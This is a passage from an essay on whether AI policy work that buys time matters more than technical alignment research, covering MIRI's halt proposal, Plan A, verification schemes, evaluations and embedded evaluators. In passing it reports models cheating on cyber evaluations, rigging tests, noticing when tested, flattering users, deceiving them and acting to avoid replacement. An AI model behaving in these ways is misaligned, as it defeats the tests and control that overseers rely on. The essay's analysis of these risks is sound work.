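In Emrik's formula, someone who fails to buy time wastes only their own effort, but Oliver Habryka thought *m* could easily be negative, meaning that the attempt could do harm. He worried that if people heard AI would be enormously powerful and dangerous, many of them would want to help build it so that they had a say in how it was used. The history of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. Habryka also thought that talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mostly helped those companies go faster. He expected laws to do badly too. If legislators demanded transparent AI, he thought, they would write clumsy rules that would probably make the systems less transparent. Still, buying time was among his top candidates for what to do himself, though the prospect of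 a community of 10,000 people all attempting it frightened him.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made a more concrete objection in reply to the sequel. He thought that about half the proposals would do harm if people carried them out badly, and he expected that they would. He considered the other half excellent, but thought safety and governance teams inside the companies were already doing them and were better placed to do so. Shah had recently asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and only two had given an argument he didn't consider clearly flawed. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, basically did what its users wanted when it was able to, and many of the people he asked had no good explanation for why a bigger version wouldn't do the same. Shah feared that large-scale outreach by such people would amount to slowing AI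 down by spreading a mass delusion.

Some readers thought Shah was too pessimistic. One estimated that learning to make a good case would take one to three months, and thought few people had tried because they could do useful research without it. Another thought a general sense that the risk is real has value even when the arguments behind it are poor. Shah agreed that such feelings matter but said they can lead people to worry about the wrong danger. If everybody concludes that AI is too unreliable to control nuclear weapons, they may keep it away from them and stop worrying about general-purpose models, which were the danger Shah had in mind.

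Two out of 19 is a poor result, even allowing that Shah was the only judge and didn't say how he picked the 19. But it is stronger evidence against relying on persuasion than against relying on rules. A company has to obey a reporting law even if its engineers can't explain the reason for it. The officials who write the law need to understand the reason, but there are far fewer of them to teach.

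### MIRI gives up on finishing in time

By 2024, MIRI had taken the argument further than anyone had in 2022. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time". In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said more bluntly that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. When Roko (2024), a forum user, asked what the institute was doing, a member of its communications team replied that it still did alignment research, "though much less than before".

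MIRI's reasoning exposes a weakness in the break-even formula, which treats every unit of research as equally valuable. If alignment needs 40 more years of work and AI arrives in ten, neither 12 extra days nor ten extra years of one person's research would help. Only a very long delay would help. Someone with this view can agree with Linch that one person's efforts are almost certain to fail and still conclude that everyone should try to stop AI.

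The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what a very long delay would involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor any run above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 was a leading AI chip in 2025, when 16 of them cost about $500,000. People could keep using existing models.

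The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, a ban Scher and colleagues say they regret but consider necessary. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a developer could get the same result with less than half a percent of the original computing power. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough.

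Scher and colleagues are less specific about how researchers would use the time. They say the halt could last decades. It might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in their field and experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at everything. Governments could also use the time to prepare for mass unemployment and for the danger of a few people controlling the technology. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt the usual argument that a short pause is enough because AIs could do the alignment research. The first human-level AIs may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on.

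Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. Another draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and don't know international law well. This resembles the 2022 disclaimer, though the people making it had since moved from conference invitations to drafting treaty clauses.

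### Plan A: a slowdown with a deadline

Larsen returned to the argument in July 2026 as first-named author of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, written with Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and three others. *AI 2040* presents a detailed scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, America and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo explained the purpose to Axios' *First look* (2026) in nearly the same terms as the 2022 post, saying that delay gives society "more time to solve the various problems" that superintelligence creates.

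Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design and make them. They then trace existing chips, and the project thinks they could find 98.5% of them. Next, they move all the chips into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop. Companies keep training better models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts.

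The alignment work happens during the pause at that level. Companies keep the AIs in guarded data centres, where other companies' AIs watch them and teams of humans keep testing the security. Researchers use what help they can safely get to make the AIs more honest, then set vast numbers of them to work on alignment, hoping to replace today's systems with provably safe ones. If that fails, the pause can continue. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough, but that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might finish in a few years.

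In 2022, AI assistants were one of several advantages of end time. Plan A depends on them for almost everything, and *p* in Emrik's formula goes from 300 people to a billion machines. This reliance on AI is also where Plan A differs from MIRI's proposal. If human-level AIs will do honest alignment work, or if people can watch them closely enough to catch dishonest work, a few years at the right moment are worth more than decades of human effort. Otherwise, the billion AI researchers add little, and MIRI's open-ended halt makes more sense.

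Alexander's main argument against halting for longer as a precaution is that agreements collapse. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Meanwhile, one side might use the hidden 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI in secret, which the project thinks would take more than ten years. Training also comes to need less computing power, until a few scattered supercomputers are enough. So the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

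If the deal collapsed, everyone could be worse off than if they had never made it. Kokotajlo points out that the world would by then have perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power, so a new race would be even faster than the one the deal had stopped. The deal would have added years early on but left less time at the end. To prevent this, Plan A calls for new data centres to be destroyed if the deal fails. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or America could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a war.

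One reader of the AI Futures Project's forum announcement proposed dismantling the chip factories, since rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a failed deal. A member of the project thought this might be as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much bigger advantage if the world had given up the rest of its chips. The same reader doubted that officials could slow the invention of better training methods, which Plan A also requires. The reader imagined an American agency with 200 staff, 50 of whom had joined over an environmental issue. In that scenario, by the time the agency had asked India about a suspicious new technique, everyone else would have copied it. The reader guessed that regulators could at best halve the pace of such research. If so, some of Plan A's ten years would be lost even if nobody broke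 the deal.

*AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5-20%, and Kokotajlo sees a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the concessions most likely to attract China are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. If a group could raise the chance of a ten-year delay by one percentage point, it would add about five weeks to the expected delay. For the roughly 600 technical researchers in McAleese's 2025 count, that is 60 years of extra research, as much as 15 of them would do between 2026 and 2030. By this estimate, a team of ten that could add the percentage point would contribute more by working on policy, while a team of 50 would contribute more by staying in technical research, unless the extra time came with trustworthy AI assistants. Nobody knows how large a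 team would actually be needed.

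## Does alignment research make policy workable?

A government can't require companies to build safe AI if nobody knows how to build it. Officials also need ways to tell dangerous models from harmless ones and to check whether companies have kept their promises. Technical researchers supply a little of each, so policy may depend on them as much as they depend on any extra time policy gives them. But strictly speaking, only the work on building safe systems is alignment research. Most of what officials use today comes from people who test models or design ways to inspect them.

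### Lowering the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, distinguished two ways to deal with it in his 2019 talk *Current Work in AI Alignment*. Researchers can reduce the tax by finding more efficient ways to make a system safe. Or people can get developers to accept the tax at its present size, for instance by persuading a company's leaders to care more about safety or by arranging for its rivals to accept the tax too. Policy specialists mostly work on the second approach.

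Suppose the safe version of a model would cost $100 million more to build than the unsafe one, and the company would voluntarily spend up to $30 million on safety to protect its reputation. If a regulator introduces a penalty that the company expects to cost it $40 million for shipping the unsafe version, the company will spend up to $70 million, which still isn't enough. If researchers instead cut the extra cost to $60 million and there is no penalty, the company won't build the safe version because it will spend only $30 million. With both the penalty and the cheaper method, it will. If researchers cut the extra cost to $20 million, the company will build the safe version even without a penalty.

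Aligning a model has sometimes taken little extra computing power. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that turning the largest GPT-3 model into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The first version got worse at translation and reading comprehension, a loss the paper called an alignment tax, but mixing in some of the original training text greatly reduced it. Users preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and it was developed without a government requirement.

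The alignment taxes that worry people are harder for policy to handle. Three months of extra testing might cost a developer little money but use up half of a six-month lead over competitors. No one can build a safe superintelligence at any price, so a government that wants safety can only forbid the unsafe version, which is roughly MIRI's position.

A strict rule can sometimes come before the research needed to meet it, and prompt that research. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 told carmakers to cut their main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within a few years, although they had no proven way to do it. The government had to postpone the deadlines, but most new American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. It helped that anyone with the right instrument could measure exhaust emissions.

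### Something for a rule to refer to

Evaluations are the closest thing AI has to an exhaust test. Britain's AI Security Institute exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. Legislators and companies can use evaluation results to write rules under which a model that shows a certain dangerous ability must have certain protections before release.

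A rule that requires a developer to prove its model safe is much harder to write. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a technical research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, acknowledges that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. A model may be able to do worse than anything testers find. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests missed how sycophantic a version of GPT-4o had become, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. So officials can act on a failed test with some confidence, but they can conclude much less from a pass.

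Even a score that looks precise depends on the tester's choices. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A law that refers to a score would therefore have to specify that limit too. In July the institute reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations. Some models also notice when someone is testing them. According to the Singapore Consensus, Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 remarked on this so often that Apollo couldn't treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A technical researcher might reasonably want another year to work on these problems, but a civil servant with a deadline that week has to put a number in the draft.

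### From a hacking test to a decision

The best recent example of a measurement that officials could use comes from cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks for AI models to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

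The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, working with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger defences than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weakness planted for the model to find. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168.

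These conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop public users from using the model this way. That was sensible, because it wanted to know what the model can do, and people sometimes get around safeguards. But it means the result shows the model's ability, not what a customer can do with it today.

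OpenAI has its own scale for such abilities, and the threshold at issue here is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical, and it expanded its testing of safeguards and security. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch in November. The institute says its results support the rating for both models.

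Zero Energy is decent evidence on attacks from a general goal but weaker evidence about flaws in real critical systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is more relevant to those flaws because it covers a suite of tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the suite's "Hard" challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". This doesn't necessarily contradict the rating, because a model can qualify by either route. It is still unclear whether a network with nobody guarding it counts as a "hardened target". If the definition were in a law, lawyers would argue over that phrase as they do over "serious" in the draft incident rule.

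So the test informed a judgement about risk, but OpenAI had written the threshold, applied it to its own product and decided what should follow. It released the model with safeguards. The institute had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and published its results about two weeks after the launch. The quickest official response came from the National Cyber Security Centre, which advised organisations that might be attacked to reassess their resilience. A government could use the same evidence to decide whether a company may release a model, but it would need a law giving it that power, which evaluators cannot provide.

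Such a law should name a body that sets the tests and can replace them, rather than a particular test. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy to stay hard enough for a lot longer. The range was already too easy the first time anyone used it, and a parliament can't amend a statute nearly that quickly.

The safeguards also protect people only while the ability stays in models that a company controls. In mid-2026 the institute estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra will be downloadable by mid-2027, and users will be able to remove its safeguards. Researchers don't yet have a good remedy to offer legislators. The institute reported in October that filtering dangerous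 material out of the training data worked well for protein models, but that further training by users might undo the effect.

### Checking that companies comply

When a government passes a rule, someone has to check that companies obey it, preferably without learning all their trade secrets. This is a large part of technical AI governance. The field's founding survey, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel, Bucknall, Casper and colleagues, mostly describes things nobody can do well yet. It lists six tasks a regulator might need to do: assess systems, get access to them, verify claims about them, secure them, turn general principles into procedures, and monitor the wider industry. It also covers how each would work for data, computing power, models and deployment.

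Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how an inspector might enforce a limit on the size of training runs, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement. AI chips would occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings for each run. An inspector would pick some chips, read the fingerprints and ask the developer which run had produced them. To check the answer, the inspector would repeat short stretches of the training and see whether they led from one saved state of the model to the next. A company that had hidden a large run would have fingerprints it couldn't explain. The scheme fails if the company can also hide the chips, so somebody has to keep track of who owns them.

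*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) combines security features inside chips with separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that a cheater would have to defeat several methods at once. It acknowledges that some of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested. The Singapore Consensus calls for hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing proprietary information. It also describes "double-blind" testing, where the evaluator can't copy the model and the developer can't see the tests, so the developer can't train its model to pass them. The Consensus considers such facilities possible but says that few developers use what is already available.

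Proposals to halt AI depend more on this kind of work than on alignment. An international halt could begin without any progress on alignment, but it wouldn't last long if America and China couldn't check each other's data centres.

### Evaluators inside the companies

For now, outsiders who want to know what a company is doing mostly have to go there and look. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can see that material and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar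 to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides which passages fall into them.

The limits on publishing mattered within three weeks. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which helps, but they can't check the reasoning themselves. Even the people who saw all the evidence were very unsure how to interpret some of it.

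An earlier pilot had gone more smoothly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and with a few exceptions marked in the report, no redaction affected anything important to the conclusions. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the November study was about how fast Anthropic can improve its models, which its rivals would want to know, while the pilot was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers.

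Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is badly misleading. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff for the job, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and isn't independent in the way an auditor has to be. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

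Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. A bank examiner who finds something alarming has a government's backing, whereas METR can only publish its findings, and only what remains after redaction. The criticism of METR's independence is fair in principle, but so far METR hasn't acted as if it were beholden to the companies it reviews. In May 2026, it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

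A legislature could fix part of this fairly easily by requiring that a regulator receive the unredacted version. Rivals still wouldn't see the company's secrets, but someone with legal powers would see the evidence. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. But access won't solve every problem. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, warned that evaluators who use inconsistent methods produce results that are hard to compare. They may also miss the effect of the software around a model, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

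### Will companies use a fix they already have?

The forum post *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, by a user called sammyboiz, objects that even if an independent researcher finds a safeguard, the company that needs it may not use it, because doing so takes time and effort that a competitor might not spend. In the numerical example above, the company would voluntarily spend $30 million. If its main rival spends nothing and ships two months earlier, that figure could soon be zero.

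The Singapore Consensus largely confirms this, even though its purpose is to attract money for technical research. It says that market incentives failed to prevent incidents that researchers already knew how to mitigate, and that science needs the policy community's help. The clearest case is AI-generated sexual abuse material, where the science is comparatively mature but common standards, and companies that apply them, are mostly missing. The contributors included campaigners and officials as well as scientists, so this isn't purely an admission by technical researchers, but staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also contributed.

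Optimists reply that companies will adopt most good safety ideas quickly because safe AI sells better than unsafe AI. That is plausible for faults that customers notice. If a coding model keeps rigging its tests, the people who pay for it will complain. It is much less plausible when the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer, such as a child whose photograph a stranger has altered, or when the risk is a small chance of catastrophe, which doesn't show up in sales figures.

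The objection is a good argument against relying on research alone, but it does little to weaken the claim that research makes policy workable, and may even support it. Research produces a fix that legislators could not otherwise have required. Once some companies use it, legislators can require the rest to do the same, and those companies can hardly claim it is impossible.

### Research that also speeds up AI

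Another of sammyboiz's objections is that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, and so brings powerful AI closer. According to the post, Connor Leahy has begged researchers to stop publishing work on interpretability. InstructGPT shows how the same work can improve both safety and usefulness. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That is a safety result if the aim is for models to do what users intend, but it also makes the model a much better product.

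This is awkward for anyone who hopes to lower the alignment tax until companies adopt safety methods voluntarily. A method can reach that point by making the model more useful, which brings in money for building the next one. The safety methods that need no help from policy may therefore be the ones that speed up AI development most. A method that only makes a model safer won't have that effect, but someone will probably have to force companies to use it.

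Tests and inspection tools do better in this respect. The Singapore Consensus counts some risk evaluations and verification methods among its "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing what they learn, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. But information used to assess risk can also help rivals. In November, Anthropic redacted information that METR had gathered for a risk assessment, and its stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

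### When a partial success takes the pressure off

Alignment research might also make just enough progress for politicians to relax. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens, but the discussion under sammyboiz's post shows how it could. One commenter, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that language models already did roughly what people asked and didn't resist being shut down, so alignment looked much easier than people had expected in 2015. The commenter said that governance should secure ways to delay AI if alignment is hard, but concentrate on criminals and the risk of war if it is easy.

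That is a reasonable way to set priorities if the good behaviour is real and lasts. By 2026 the evidence was less reassuring. The Singapore Consensus cites experiments in which models used what ability they had to undermine human control, for example to avoid being replaced, although it says their present abilities are insufficient for a real loss of control. A politician who had dropped plans for a slowdown because GPT-4 behaved well would have had to revive them two years later, with less time left.

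Researchers who look for problems tend to counter complacency. The Zero Energy result prompted a warning from a national authority within a day or so, and METR's review in May did not support a reassuring conclusion that Anthropic had already published. The risk of complacency comes mainly from good news that reaches officials without its caveats. For example, "The model passed our safety tests, but it may have known they were tests" accurately summarizes some current results, and the second half matters more if a minister's memo has room for only one.

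## What decides which contribution matters more?

The arguments in the last two sections are compatible. Extra time helps only if people use it to make AI safer, and a safety method helps little if companies release dangerous systems before it's ready. People disagree about whether time or safety methods are scarcer, and the answer depends on facts about AI and politics that nobody knows yet.

### Three security factors

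*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) provides the most useful vocabulary for this question, naming three "security factors". Joe Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Safety progress is our ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is our ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is our ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

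A developer has built AI up to one level of capability and knows how to build it safely up to another, which may be higher or lower. The aim is to keep development within this safe limit. Safety progress raises the limit, restraint keeps development below it, and risk evaluation shows everyone where it is.

Carlsmith compares the problem to exploring a dark cave where slime on some of the walls gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight to find it, and they need the patience to stand still until the lamp has done its work. Without the flashlight they will walk into the slime even if the lamp is superb, and if they have patience but no lamp, they will survive but won't get far. If nothing better is available, Carlsmith would accept the equivalent for AI, which is to avoid disaster by giving up some of the main benefits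 of superintelligence.

A pause shows how much the factors depend on each other. Someone has to recognize when to stop and, later, judge when it's safe to resume. In a 2026 essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith explains why the second judgement is so difficult between rival countries. Inside America, a regulator can read a company's safety case and keep its secrets from competitors. An international body would have Chinese and American staff, and each government would expect the other's staff to pass on whatever they read. Leaked secrets could speed up a hidden project, which would shorten the pause. A test that established safety without revealing how a model works would therefore make an agreement easier to negotiate, even if its inventors had no contact with diplomats.

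The factors don't correspond exactly to the two communities. Technical researchers do most of the work on safety progress, and policy specialists do much of the work on restraint. But a chief executive who delays a launch is also exercising restraint, and engineers design the inspection hardware for a treaty. Both groups work on risk evaluation. Asking which factor is furthest behind is usually more useful than asking which community matters more.

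### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and I've-got-to-start-somewhere numbers drive it. 

Suppose making powerful AI safe takes 3,000 researcher-years, and 600 technical researchers, roughly McAleese's count for 2025, have three years before that AI arrives. They would complete 1,800 researcher-years and fall 1,200 short. Several changes would close the gap.

| Change | Calculation | Researcher-years |
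|---|---|---|
| None | 600 × 3 | 1,800 |
| Two more years | 600 × 5 | 3,000 |
| 400 more researchers | 1,000 × 3 | 3,000 |
| One more year and 150 more researchers | 750 × 4 | 3,000 |

Until the gap closes, each contribution makes the other more valuable. A one-year delay adds 600 researcher-years if the field has 600 people and 750 if it has 750. An extra researcher adds three researcher-years if three years are left and four if four are left. So people have more reason to go into research if they expect a delay, and more reason to work on a delay if they expect the field to grow.

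Neither helps if developers won't pay the alignment tax, because then the researchers finish their 3,000 researcher-years and nobody uses the result.

The advice also changes with the size of the task. If safety takes only 1,500 researcher-years, the researchers finish with six months to spare, and the remaining problem is getting companies to use what they found. If it takes 30,000, the same 600 people need 50 years, and neither two more years nor 400 recruits would make much difference. Someone who believes the larger number will find MIRI's proposal for a halt of several decades much less strange.

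Above all, the model assumes that researcher-years add up, so that 3,000 people could do the whole job in one year. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, recruits need training, and nobody can study an AI model that doesn't exist yet. These constraints favour extra time over extra people. So does the possibility that a few researchers produce most of the value, since 400 ordinary recruits would then add much less than the table suggests. The model also treats every year as equally useful, although a year with good AI assistants may be worth several without them. Finally, it assumes a known point at which the work is finished. Nobody would actually know whether the field had 100 researcher-years left to do or 10,000, and the danger would probably shrink gradually.

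### Five levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, has put rough numbers on how much time different amounts of political will might provide. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, in order of decreasing will:

- Plan A: strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety, while AI becomes more powerful slowly and under control. The *AI 2040* scenario has the same name and much the same idea.
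- Plan B: the American government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work.
- Plan C: the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands the work over to AIs, perhaps by rather improvised methods.
- Plan D: the company as a whole has little interest, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.
- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

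Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, not based on any experiment or formal calculation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Greenblatt came second out of 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025. That good record on nearer questions is a reason to take the estimates seriously, but nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers.

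A gap of 68 percentage points makes politics look far more important than research. I think that reading goes too far,

 because the 7% already includes ten years of well-funded research. A ten-year pause in which nobody studied alignment wouldn't come close to it. The gap also doesn't tell us how likely anyone is to move the world from Plan E to Plan A. Greenblatt's own conclusion is that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

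The plans call for different work from each group. Under Plan A, technical researchers could take on multi-year projects, while policy specialists would have to get the agreement signed and then maintain it. Under Plan C, research helps only if a company can apply it within months, and the most valuable policy work may be persuading that company to use its lead for safety. Under Plan D, a handful of researchers with access to the company's models may achieve more than a large field outside the company. Under Plan E, Greenblatt thinks the priority is to raise political will. That is mainly a job for advocates, though researchers who can show a model misbehaving may also persuade people.

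Relying on a single plan is risky because nobody knows which situation will arise. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026) makes this point about Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it says depends on at least eight conditions. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be 43%. The post recommends having several plans that would fail for different reasons. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophy paper, similarly argues that different ways of surviving advanced AI call for different responses.

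### How hard is alignment?

The main questions whose answers would change people's minds about what to work on are how hard alignment is, how soon powerful AI will arrive, whether AI will automate safety research, and whether political will can change. The first question became a public dispute in 2026.

In January, David Dalrymple, then a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. A month earlier, Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports both events and the reasons for them. Language models learn from so much human writing that they pick up human values researchers once feared they would have to teach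 from scratch. Models have also improved in steps, so developers can find mistakes in one and fix them in the next. Garriga-Alonso thinks this will continue, because new models cost too much and improve too gradually for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage.

That last argument is weaker than it was. The Zero Energy results suggest that at least some dangerous abilities appear abruptly between one model and the next. Learning from mistakes also works only if developers stop to correct them.

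In his *Dialogue* with Gabriel Alfour (2026), Dalrymple says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models grasped what it means to be good, instead of merely copying human opinions. Alfour objects that models regularly lie to him and give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Dalrymple agrees that they often deceive users, but compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. Much of his evidence comes from long conversations with models, and he thinks benchmarks measure the change poorly. Alfour replies that such conversations also change the person having them.

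A thousand hours of conversation may be good evidence for Dalrymple, but it's very little use to a civil servant, who can't convey it in a memo. Dalrymple seems to recognise the problem. The introduction to *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast page that reports his estimate has fallen below 5%, says he warns listeners not to change their minds on the strength of his conviction. Claude Fable 5 wrote the introduction and acknowledges a conflict of interest in it, since Dalrymple's thesis flatters models like Claude.

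Several researchers who are pleased with today's models still worry about later ones. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to break down once they are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* expresses both views. Its author would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human, but is still very worried about later models. The optimists and these researchers largely agree about current models, so another year of good behaviour from similar models won't settle their argument.

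Other people's estimates have risen or stayed high. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, Robins (2026) reports an increase from 3.38% a year earlier. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, doesn't see how the chance of extinction could be below 25% on the current path. These estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest, and they don't all measure the same thing. Dalrymple's excludes outcomes that many people would consider terrible. In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), Dalrymple, who appears as davidad, says that keeping the long-term future under human control should be an "anti-goal". Someone who wants humans to stay in charge can accept his 5–8% and not be much reassured.

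### What easier alignment would change

Dalrymple himself calls the remaining 5% risk of extinction unacceptable. No regulator would license an aircraft with that chance of crashing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, believes safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk we accept from nuclear reactors.

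Easier alignment weakens the case for a long delay. Carlsmith, drawing on work by Nick Bostrom, weighs how much a delay would reduce the risk from AI against the dangers people face while they wait. Each year, about 0.75% of people die, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. A year of research could easily achieve that when the risk is 45%. When the risk is 6%, lowering it to 5% would still be enough, but lowering it to 5.9% would barely meet the lowest threshold. Carlsmith concludes that at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile in a world that could manage the delay well.

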